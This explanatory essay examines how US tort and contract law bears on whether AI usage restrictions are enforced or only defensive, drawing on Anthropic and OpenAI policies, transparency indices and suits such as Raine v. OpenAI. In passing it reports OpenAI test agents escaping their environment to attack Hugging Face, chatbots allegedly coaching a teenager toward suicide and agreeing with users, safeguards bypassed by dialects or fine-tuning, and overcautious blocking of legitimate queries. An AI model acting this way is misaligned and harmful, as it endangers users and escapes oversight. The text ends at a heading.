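# How Liability Law Shapes Whether AI Use Restrictions Are Genuine or Defensive

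## What use restrictions are and how a developer can be sued

AI developers publish rules on what people may not do with their models. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids users to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons and explosives. It specifically names targeting software, armed drones and the precursors of chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, have a shorter ban on developing, procuring or using weapons.

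A rule of this kind is a use restriction. It can keep someone from building a bomb, and it can also help the developer after a bomb has gone off, because the developer can then say that it forbade this use and that the user is to blame. Anthropic gives only prevention as its aim. That may well be sincere, but the wording would look the same if the aim were to protect the company. To find out what a restriction does, one has to look at how the developer enforces it.

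### Policy, contract term and technical safeguard

People use "policy" loosely to mean a published text, a contract term or a piece of software, and the outcome of a lawsuit can depend on which one is at issue.

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected published usage policies from 30 developers and contrasted them with model cards, the information sheets developers release alongside a model. A model card may list uses the developer considers out of scope, but nobody can enforce it as a contract. A usage policy becomes binding because the developer writes it into its terms of service or a licence.

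Use restrictions become binding through contracts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers and their users must follow the Usage Policy when using the models, and Anthropic may suspend a customer when it reasonably believes that someone has broken the policy. Individuals who sign up for ChatGPT accept a similar clause in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), and business customers promise OpenAI not to let their end users violate its policies. A contract can also differ from the published policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI grants partners exceptions case by case.

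A technical safeguard is a measure in the product or service that blocks, detects or limits the forbidden use, whether or not the user has read the policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests to the Claude Fable 5 model and its answers for dangerous biology. When a classifier flags an exchange, the request goes to Opus 5, a model that is weaker at biology and so cannot help an attacker as much. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes other safeguards, including training the model to decline harmful requests and warning or banning accounts that show a pattern of violations.

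The policy and the safeguards do not restrict exactly the same uses. Anthropic tells users that a block does not necessarily mean they have broken a rule, and the biology classifier has a safety margin that catches many innocent questions. Conversely, the policy contains dozens of prohibitions, but the company mentions real-time safeguards only "in select domains".

Restrictions can therefore be classified without judging the developer's motives. A restriction is genuine if it is backed by measures that make the forbidden use less likely, and defensive if its main effect is to improve the developer's legal position after harm occurs. A filter that blocks bomb-making requests is a genuine restriction even if the company installed it only because its lawyers feared liability. If a company never checks what users do, its ban on bomb-making is at best defensive, however much its founders care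 about preventing it.

A use restriction can be both genuine and defensive. A filter that stops most bomb-makers protects the public, and it also protects the developer because it is good evidence of reasonable care. A single ban may also be genuine in one part and defensive in another, for example if the developer uses classifiers to monitor for pathogens but doesn't monitor for home-made guns at all.

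### The bomber, the passer-by and the developer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him build a bomb, which the terms he accepted forbid. The model helps him anyway, and the bomb injures a woman walking past, who has never used the chatbot. She can sue the bomber, but bombers rarely have the money to pay damages, so her lawyers will seriously consider suing the developer.

Plaintiffs have already filed suits like this. DeBois (2026), in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*, reported that a Pennsylvania woman had sued OpenAI in federal court over her injuries in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported that OpenAI faced more than 50 such suits by September 2026, including 30 new ones over the school massacre at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

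The passer-by's most obvious claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. US tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, is mostly state law and varies in its details, but in almost every state she would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Her hospital bills make damage easy to prove, but duty is harder to establish. Courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crimes, and a developer with a vast number of users will argue that it owed no duty to a stranger it could not have identified. OpenAI has made roughly this argument in Florida. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the university shooting, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a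 warning that might have stopped him.

To prove causation, she has to show that the model's help made a difference. If the man could have found the same instructions on a forum in ten minutes, the developer will argue that its model changed nothing. The strength of that argument depends on the model and the subject. Anthropic, for example, would have difficulty making it about biology, because it has written that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities in that field that are available nowhere else. She must also persuade the court that the man's crime did not break the causal link between the developer's conduct and her injury, which often depends mainly on whether the developer should have foreseen such a crime.

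Breach means that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Enforced and unenforced restrictions differ most on this element. The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a case about the loss of a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 the barge broke adrift in New York Harbor, ran into a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man who lived aboard and looked after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and nobody noticed the leak.

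Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. In his words, "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P". So the owner must take the precaution when

B < P × L

and is negligent if it does not. Hand held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, and he cut what it could recover for the sinking. He did not demand a permanent watch. Whether a bargee had to be aboard at night he left open, adding that the custom of the harbour might settle it.

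In the bomb example, using invented numbers, a filter costs the developer $3 million a year, including engineering and lost customers. Without the filter, there is a 1 in 20 chance each year of a bombing that does $100 million of harm, so the expected harm (P × L) is $5 million a year. If the filter would stop every such bombing, a developer that skips it has breached its duty. If it would stop only half of them, it prevents $2.5 million of expected harm a year, which is less than it costs, and the developer may leave it out. Because the burden (B) is compared with the harm a precaution would actually prevent, the less effective a safeguard is, the harder it is to argue that the developer had a duty to adopt it.

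In practice, nobody has numbers this exact. For rare attacks P is mostly guesswork, and B includes the legitimate users a filter turns away. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, after several weeks of rewriting and retraining the classifier, it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests, though queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The burden of a safeguard can evidently fall within weeks, so a developer that once had a fair excuse for not using one may lose that excuse just as fast.

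### Defective products and deceptive promises

The passer-by might instead claim that the chatbot is a defective product, although it is disputed whether such software counts as a product. The usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, whose main definitions appear in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting that design leaves the product "not reasonably safe". As the alternative, her lawyers would point to the same model with a bomb filter, ideally a filter that a competitor already runs. The weighing resembles Hand's, but the court judges the product rather than the company's conduct. She still has to prove causation and damage.

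Under the same Restatement, a product is also defective when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced the risk. A failure-to-warn claim fits her case poorly because the bomber knew that bombs hurt people, and no notice on his screen would have protected her. A call to the police might have, but a duty to alert outsiders about a dangerous user differs from a duty to label a product. The developer can respond to all of these claims by arguing that the user misused its model, though this defence weakens the more foreseeable the misuse was.

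In a deception claim, the plaintiff, often a state attorney general, alleges that a company's public statements misled consumers. The claim does not require a physical injury. If a developer advertised that its model refuses bomb-making requests, and knew that it often complied, the state could sue before anyone built a bomb.

California brought a suit partly of this type in November 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, and it seeks civil penalties and an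 injunction ordering the company to change its practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incident did not involve misuse by a user, but the same theory would fit a developer that advertises a usage policy and does not enforce it.

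### Why the contract does not bind the stranger

Only the bomber accepted the developer's terms, and a contract generally binds only the people who enter it. OpenAI's consumer terms normally require a user with a complaint to go to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court, and bar the user from joining a class action. They also limit what the user can recover to the greater of $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months. The passer-by is not bound by these terms, so she can ask a jury for the full cost of her injuries. The developer cannot claim that she broke the usage policy, and can offer the policy only as evidence about its own care or the bomber's fault.

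The contract can still shift the cost of a judgment to a customer afterwards. Suppose the bomber had reached a Claude model through an app built by a business customer. Under an indemnity in its commercial terms, Anthropic could require that business to defend it against the passer-by's suit and cover the judgment, because the suit concerns use that violated the Usage Policy. The terms limit most liability between the two companies to 12 months' fees, but that limit does not apply to the indemnity. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. Ordinary negligence is not on that list. In this role the weapons ban is purely defensive, since it settles who pays whether or not anyone tried to stop the bomber. The indemnity is also limited by what the customer can pay, and a small app company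 could not cover the damages from a mass-casualty attack.

### How such lawsuits end

A developer will usually try to end the case early with a motion to dismiss, in which it argues that the law gives the plaintiff no claim even if every fact she alleges is true. The judge does not yet weigh evidence. OpenAI's request in Florida is such a motion. In a suit over the same shooting, a widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a motion to dismiss fails, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and she may learn from logs and emails whether anybody enforced the use restriction.

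Many cases end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays, the plaintiff drops the suit, and usually nobody admits fault. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that scraped billions of images from the web and settled a privacy suit for $50 million. A settlement can be expensive, but it leaves no ruling on who was right, so other developers learn what the case cost but little about what the law requires.

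If the passer-by wins at trial, she receives compensation for her losses. A jury may add punitive damages, also called exemplary damages, to punish the defendant and deter others. These generally require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. The developer's knowledge and intent can therefore greatly affect the size of the award, although they have no bearing on whether a restriction is genuine. A developer is most at risk if its staff knew that the model was answering bomb-making requests and did nothing beyond keeping the ban on the website.

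A lawyer wrote that ban in a few hours, but enforcing it takes engineers and computing power, and loses the developer some customers, year after year. If judges and juries look at what a developer did, the extra spending helps protect it against lawsuits from people like the passer-by. If a well-drafted sentence protects it nearly as well, a developer that cares only about its legal bills will write the sentence and not enforce it. Whether the threat of being sued makes enforcement worthwhile, or only the writing of rules, therefore depends on how much weight courts give to what the developer did.

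## Checking what enforces a written restriction

Until a lawsuit forces disclosure, outsiders cannot read a developer's logs or question its staff. Their evidence is mostly what the company publishes about itself, plus what people learn by trying the model.

### What developers forbid and what they disclose

Klyman's 2024 study shows that written rules reveal little about enforcement. He sorted the prohibitions in 30 developers' policies, as of that April, into 127 kinds. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child sexual abuse material in 21 and weapons in only seven. All 30 policies also banned illegal content in general, so leaving out a category did not mean permitting it. Klyman thought how common misinformation bans were showed that some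 developers responded more to political and reputational risk than to likely harm or legal liability.

Klyman also argued that usage policies shift responsibility and liability from the developer to the user. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, required users to indemnify Meta against any third party's claim arising from their use. Users are often badly placed to carry that responsibility. A ban on self-harm content makes sense against someone who spreads it maliciously, but it does little for a person in crisis who turns to the model for help. Klyman added that some firms may publish a policy as public relations, since it costs them nothing if they do not invest in enforcement. His argument was about incentives; he had no data on how often developers enforced their rules and left collecting it to later research.

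Developers disclosed little about enforcement in 2023. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that university researchers have compiled since that year, covered ten leading developers in its first edition. All ten published their prohibitions, but Klyman reported that only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they took enforcement action. By May 2024, ten of 14 developers had disclosed at least some high-level details of enforcement. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

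The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on five points about usage policies, two of which covered the method of enforcement and statistics on it. Every company earned the points for saying who may use its model and for what. Only Anthropic earned all five. Six companies, including OpenAI and xAI, earned three, so each missed at least one of the enforcement points. Meta earned only two, so it missed both enforcement points. At least seven of the 13 therefore missed one or both. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier three in ten, because the researchers changed the list of companies and made several criteria stricter.

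Some companies had also become less open. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI had described its reviewers, classifiers, warnings and bans in the documentation for GPT-4. For its later o3 model, OpenAI disclosed little except that the model can refuse to generate an image when a prompt may break the rules. OpenAI may have enforced its policy just as strictly as before, but outsiders had less information to check this.

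All 13 companies published their terms of use, but only four released risk evaluation results with the model. The researchers noted that terms of use can help a developer defend itself in court, whereas reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely. The public record is therefore likely to lean towards documents that help the company.

### Seven checks

A reader can ask seven questions about any published restriction, starting with those that take the least digging:

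1. Does the rule define the forbidden use precisely enough to detect?
2. Does the developer know who the user is?
3. Do refusals, classifiers or access limits stand in the way?
4. Does anyone monitor use?
5. What follows a breach?
6. Can a banned user return?
7. Does anyone outside the company verify the answers?

Readers can judge a restriction's **precision** from its text and earlier versions. Llama 2's policy banned uses related to operating "heavy machinery" that risked injury, but didn't define the term. Klyman pointed out that a robotics company turning spoken instructions into robot commands might be in breach. Nobody can build a reliable detector for a category that loose. Anthropic made its policy more precise in September 2025. After a report on how people had misused its models, it added a section setting out which attacks on computers and networks it prohibits, according to its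 *Usage policy update* (2025).

A long list of prohibitions can give a misleading impression of enforcement. In Klyman's sample, developers that let anyone download their models had an average of 24.5 kinds of prohibition, compared with 20 for the others, although they have the least power to enforce them. He suggested that developers may have less to lose by adding a ban they cannot enforce, though many of these developers also reuse the same standard licences.

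**Identity** Sign-up pages and policy changelogs show what a developer asks of its customers. OpenAI used to make software developers register their applications, but replaced this in November 2022 with automated and manual monitoring. Since November 2026 its policy has set out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic lets researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary from a site that tracks companies' terms. These programmes provide little information about ordinary users. When someone reaches a model through another company's app, the developer may know who the app company is but nothing about the person using it.

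**Barriers.** Testing a model's safeguards is the easiest check to try at home, but also the easiest to get wrong, because a model that refuses a blunt request may answer a disguised one. Klyman cites researchers who got past safeguards with uncommon dialects and appeals to authority, and others who removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). The models in those experiments are now old, so the results show how safeguards fail but not how often current ones do. Developers' own measurements of how well their safeguards work would be better evidence, but in 2025 Wan and colleagues found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published any. None of the three released enough information for outsiders to repeat the tests.

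Policies and privacy notices usually say whether the company monitors what users do. A sentence such as "we monitor for misuse" is weak evidence that a particular restriction is enforced, because a company could truthfully say it while scanning only one product for one kind of abuse. The reader needs to know which products and rules the monitoring covers.

More monitoring has drawbacks. To find the bomb-maker, software and sometimes employees have to examine the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Some of those people are discussing their mental health, and Klyman noted that vulnerable users may trigger a self-harm rule just by asking for advice. Monitoring can also lead to privacy breaches if the company protects its records badly. Strict enforcement also produces more mistaken refusals, for example when social workers want help making drug use less dangerous. A developer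 may therefore have a legitimate reason to monitor less, and the loss of privacy arguably counts as part of the burden of precaution in Hand's formula.

**Consequences.** Some developers publish how many accounts they ban. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* reports 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

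This proves that Anthropic enforces something, but not that it has become eight times stricter, since the number of users, the amount of abuse and the quality of detection may all have changed. The totals also mix different offences, so an account opened from an unsupported country may count the same as one whose user asked for nerve gas. The two 2025 editions mentioned only Usage Policy violations, while the 2026 editions add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries.

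Appeals give some indication of how accurate bans are. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. In late 2024 the share was about 4%. Someone evidently reviews these cases, and a fair number of the bans were mistakes.

Figures for a single rule are much more useful. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for suspected abuse. Most of these reports came from matching uploads against known abuse images. Readers can therefore see the rule, the detection method and the result.

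A person whose account is banned can open another. ConductAtlas lists a clause in Anthropic's policy against using alternate accounts to get around a ban, but that clause is also a written restriction that needs enforcing. The company could provide convincing evidence of enforcement by describing how it recognises returning users or reporting how many it has caught. Without that evidence, 11.4 million banned accounts could belong to far fewer people. A ban also does not remove the danger. OpenAI's ban on an account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker did not prevent the massacre.

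**Outside verification.** Nearly everything above comes from the developers. The law sometimes requires them to report, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for certain features of Claude.ai. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's detection systems and user reporting, but a required report is not an inspection. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives points for disclosure whether or not the disclosed measures work, and it depends partly on companies' cooperation. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

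Five of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. These evaluators can show what a model will do when someone attacks it, but not whether the company catches and bans the attacker. Uninvited researchers risk losing their accounts. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policy, and OpenAI's current rules forbid "unsolicited safety testing". A restriction may have no published failures because few people had permission to look for them.

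### Where the developer cannot see

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A user can then run the model on a private computer, where the developer sees no requests and has no account to suspend. Other people can also train away any refusals the developer trained into the model. The legal threat is uncertain too, because the licences for these models are a type of copyright licence, and Klyman noted that it is unclear whether copyright covers a model at all. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the answer to most of the seven questions is "no".

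Enforcement is also hard to check when a model runs on another company's cloud. In 2024 Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including its own, and Anthropic's list of prohibitions agreed with each of the others' on fewer than 60% of the 127 kinds. Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules to honour every policy. Klyman found little evidence that such hosts were doing so. In private deployments the records may stay with the customer. Wan and colleagues reported that IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, said they lacked information from customers about how people used their models. The document to look for is the contract between developer and host, which should set out who monitors use and who must report a breach, but it is seldom public. A developer's general statement about monitoring may describe only its own app.

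On a classified network, secrecy rules can keep most of the developer's own staff from seeing the logs. When OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement, it wrote that other labs had "relied primarily on usage policies" as safeguards in national security work. OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it was promoting its own contract against a competitor's, but the claim is plausible because a contract clause is the obvious fallback when a developer cannot monitor how its model is used.

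### Two weapons bans compared

The table applies the seven checks to Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons bans, using mainly the companies' own documents. The details of Anthropic's clause come from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), which preserves the April 2026 wording. Anthropic has since revised that wording.

| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Names specific acts, such as evading controls on buying weapons or altering an agent to defeat medical countermeasures | One line on developing, procuring or using weapons, conventional or otherwise |
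| Identity | Verification programmes for some researchers | Approval for national security and police uses and for services that pass on direct access |
| Barriers | Classifiers for dangerous biology on Fable 5 | Bans circumventing safeguards, without saying which ones cover weapons |
| Monitoring | A Safeguards team runs detection systems | A general statement that the company monitors |
| Consequences | Warning, throttling, suspension or termination; ban totals not split by rule | Loss of access or other penalties; no totals in the policy |
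| Return | Appeals; a clause against alternate accounts | Appeals |
| Outside verification | Named outside risk evaluators in 2025 | Named outside risk evaluators in 2025 |

Anthropic's ban on biological weapons is a genuine restriction because the Fable 5 classifiers enforce it. There is much less evidence that its ban on home-made guns is genuine. The only evidence is general monitoring and a total count of banned users, which includes people in unsupported countries.

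OpenAI's policy shows that a rule exists, that some customers need approval and that the company says it monitors use, but the policy alone does not show whether a request for gun parts would meet any resistance. Calling the ban merely defensive would still be wrong, because OpenAI was one of the three companies that published measurements of their safeguards in 2025. To settle the matter, a reader would need to find the safety documentation for the particular model and see which weapons the tests covered. Both companies also make exceptions for some government customers, so the public text may not describe what a military user is allowed to do.

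### Rules that work without enforcement

These checks may undervalue a rule that nobody enforces. Klyman argued that use restrictions can dissuade people regardless of enforcement, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors. Businesses especially have lawyers who worry about breach of contract. He also suggested that some developers leave restrictions out of their licences because a cautious client's lawyers might recommend a different model. If so, those lawyers take the written rules seriously. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier. This also suggests that written rules can affect behaviour, since a company has little reason to remove a rule that stops nobody.

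The objection is partly right. A contract that a customer's lawyers will obey does make the forbidden use less likely, so a restriction can be genuine for that customer even if no software enforces it. But Klyman argues this without measuring how many companies hold back. The best evidence would be the developer cutting off a paying business. Klyman mentions reports that OpenAI suspended ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, over a term against building competing models. That term protected OpenAI's own business, so the suspension is little evidence of whether OpenAI would give up revenue to enforce a weapons ban.

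Large customers can also negotiate private contracts that permit what the public policy forbids. If a weapons manufacturer has one, an outsider reading the policy would wrongly conclude that the ban was keeping the manufacturer away. The threat of liability for breach of contract also deters only people who have something to lose from it. Someone building a bomb already risks prison for murder, so that threat would not stop them.

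## When a written restriction protects the developer in court

A written restriction that fails to stop the bomber can still help the developer when his victims sue. The developer's lawyers can argue that the bomber misused the product, ignored a warning, deserves most or all of the blame, or agreed not to hold the developer responsible. These arguments work much better against the bomber than against his victims, and most of them weaken if the developer could easily have blocked the forbidden use.

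OpenAI has made several of these arguments in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, but no jury has decided that case. The closest comparable cases that juries have decided involve Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla told drivers to use part of the system only on certain roads, but the system also worked on others.

### Misuse and warnings

In a misuse defence, the maker argues that its product was reasonably safe for its proper uses and that an improper use caused the harm. A usage policy supports this defence by stating which uses are improper. A written policy matters more for a chatbot than for a ladder because a chatbot has no obvious single purpose.

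The main limit on this defence is foreseeable misuse. Judge Beth Bloom set out Florida's version of the rule in one of the Tesla cases (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025). Under Florida's consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, either in its intended use or in a use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A company that forbids people to use its model for self-harm has evidently anticipated that use, so the ban weakens any claim that the use was unforeseeable, even as it supports the claim that it was unauthorised.

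Foreseeing a misuse doesn't make the maker liable for it, or every knife manufacturer would be liable for stabbings. Florida courts, as Bloom noted, do not require the safest possible design or treat manufacturers as insurers against every foreseeable accident. Under Florida's other test, risk-utility, the plaintiff must show a reasonable alternative design, as under the Restatement (Third).

A maker might argue that it warned users about a danger instead of removing it. The older Restatement (Second) of Torts supports this defense. A comment to section 402A says that a seller who gives a warning may assume that users will heed it, and that a product which is safe if they do is not defective. The Restatement (Third) rejects that position. Under the Third, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in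 place. For example, a factory that leaves an affordable blade guard off a saw can't make up for it with a warning sticker.

A chatbot's written ban on bomb-making therefore does not replace a filter that works and is reasonably cheap. If no reasonable filter exists, the written rule may be all that design law requires. The misuse defence is therefore strongest for uses that are hard to detect, such as a question about fertiliser that a farmer and a bomber would phrase the same way. But states follow the Restatement (Third) to different degrees, and a developer might do better in a state whose courts still give weight to the older rule.

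A warning also has to be adequate. Bloom applied Florida cases under which a warning must tell users what may happen if they disobey, such as serious injury or death. Tesla's dashboard messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention the consequences. Bloom treated them as instructions, which do not satisfy the duty to warn. Most usage policies would probably meet the same objection. For example, "Don't use this for self-harm" is an instruction. To warn a distressed person, the developer would have to tell him, somewhere he would see it, that the model may agree with him when he is wrong.

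Few people read usage policies, and in Florida this can help the company in court. A plaintiff usually cannot claim that an inadequate warning caused the harm if the user never read it, because better wording would not have changed what the user did. An exception applies if the company put the warning where users were unlikely to find it.

### Blaming someone else

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the restriction is evidence of the user's share. Suppose a user ignores a clear rule, suffers $10 million of harm and sues the developer, and the jury finds him 60% at fault. In California, which reduces damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault, he would still collect $4 million. In most states he would collect nothing, because he bears more than half the fault.

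An injured stranger bears no fault, so the developer can't reduce her damages by blaming her. It can still ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the bomber, and in some states it would pay only its own percentage. In others it could also have to pay some or all of the bomber's share, which matters a great deal when he has no money. Some states also don't let a careless defendant reduce its share by blaming someone who committed a crime deliberately.

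The developer may go further and argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation, making it an "intervening" or "superseding" cause, so that the developer's own share is zero. OpenAI appears to argue along these lines in its motion to dismiss the Florida State University suit, which Law360 reported. A usage policy helps this argument a little by showing that the developer did not invite the crime. But a foreseeable act usually does not break the chain, and an injury can have several legal causes. Bloom quoted the Florida Supreme Court's statement that a cause need not be "the exclusive or even the primary cause". Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act too, with exceptions such as when the defendant's conduct caused the mental state that led to it.

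### Disclaimers and indemnities

Some restrictions work mainly as disclaimers. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to forbid using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a professional was involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) quoted Brenda Leong, a lawyer who directs an AI practice, saying that the company meant to shift responsibility to the user. OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaved, and ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. This is one of the clearest public examples of a defensive restriction, though it may have led some careful users to consult a lawyer.

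Such a clause has some legal value. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the clause makes a malpractice claim harder, since malpractice normally requires an agreement to give legal advice. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, thought OpenAI could countersue a user for breaching the terms, but doubted that the change would be a sufficient defence.

Disclaimers give developers little protection against claims for physical injury. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a disclaimer or waiver does not defeat an otherwise valid product-liability claim for harm to a person from a new product, and EU law also forbids such exclusions. A developer could try to avoid this rule by arguing that its chatbot is a service, which would let it rely on the general law of waivers, which varies by state. Even then, its consumer terms would not bind a passer-by or a state enforcing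 its own laws, such as the eight states whose attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Written terms also protect the developer less when the user is a minor. California's Family Code lets minors disaffirm, or cancel, most contracts, and lets their heirs do so if they die. The parents of a teenager who has died may therefore be able to escape the arbitration clause and the damages cap. The developer could still use the terms as evidence, as it could against the passer-by.

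An indemnity like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms avoids most of these difficulties because both parties are businesses, but it is not a defence against a claim by the victim.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, they claimed wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and alleged that ChatGPT had guided their son through preparations for his death and offered to write a suicide note. Part of the case rests on strict product liability, which does not require them to prove carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website,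 describes their argument as a consumer-expectation claim that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company argued that he had broken its terms by using the service while underage, and that it also forbade using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. It also said the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

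Lawyers routinely plead every defence they might later need, so the list of five kinds of misuse may reveal less about OpenAI's trial strategy than the press coverage suggested. The words "in whole or in part" allow OpenAI to argue comparative fault as well as deny liability completely.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He said the company had twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If he can prove this, OpenAI will find it much harder to maintain its misuse defence, because its terms would have forbidden a conversation that it had trained ChatGPT to continue. Adam also typed messages into the program without altering it, unlike a person who removes the guard from a saw.

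OpenAI may have a good answer to part of this, because a model that refuses to discuss suicide at all could leave someone without help when they most need it. A rule requiring the model to engage may therefore be the safer design. The dispute would then be about what ChatGPT did in those conversations, which the usage policy does not settle.

The 100 referrals are probably better evidence for OpenAI than its terms, because they show that the product responded to the danger. But they also show that it detected the danger about 100 times and continued the conversation. Adam's parents say that he easily got past the warnings. A jury could ask why the system did not end the conversation or alert a parent. After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts for teenagers in distress. The California Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Ault v. International Harvester* allows plaintiffs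 in strict-liability cases to use such changes as evidence that the earlier product was defective.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the case with similar ones, so that one judge could manage them together. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covers 12 cases from four counties, now called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. Murphy paused all the cases until a coordination judge was appointed, including challenges to the complaints, which might have produced an early ruling on some of the defences.

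The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the petition's breakdown of the first eight cases. Five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors. The petitioners objected to much the same features in every case, including ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users. They expected OpenAI to raise the same defences each time, so a ruling on misuse in one case could affect the others.

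The proceeding has continued to attract new suits. Tech Observer reported one in May 2026 from Paul Hebert, who alleges that OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the San Francisco litigation as ongoing, with a father from Lebanon among the plaintiffs. No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence by then, so nobody yet knows how much a ban on self-harm protects a chatbot developer when its own product took part in the forbidden use.

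### The road limit in Tesla's manual

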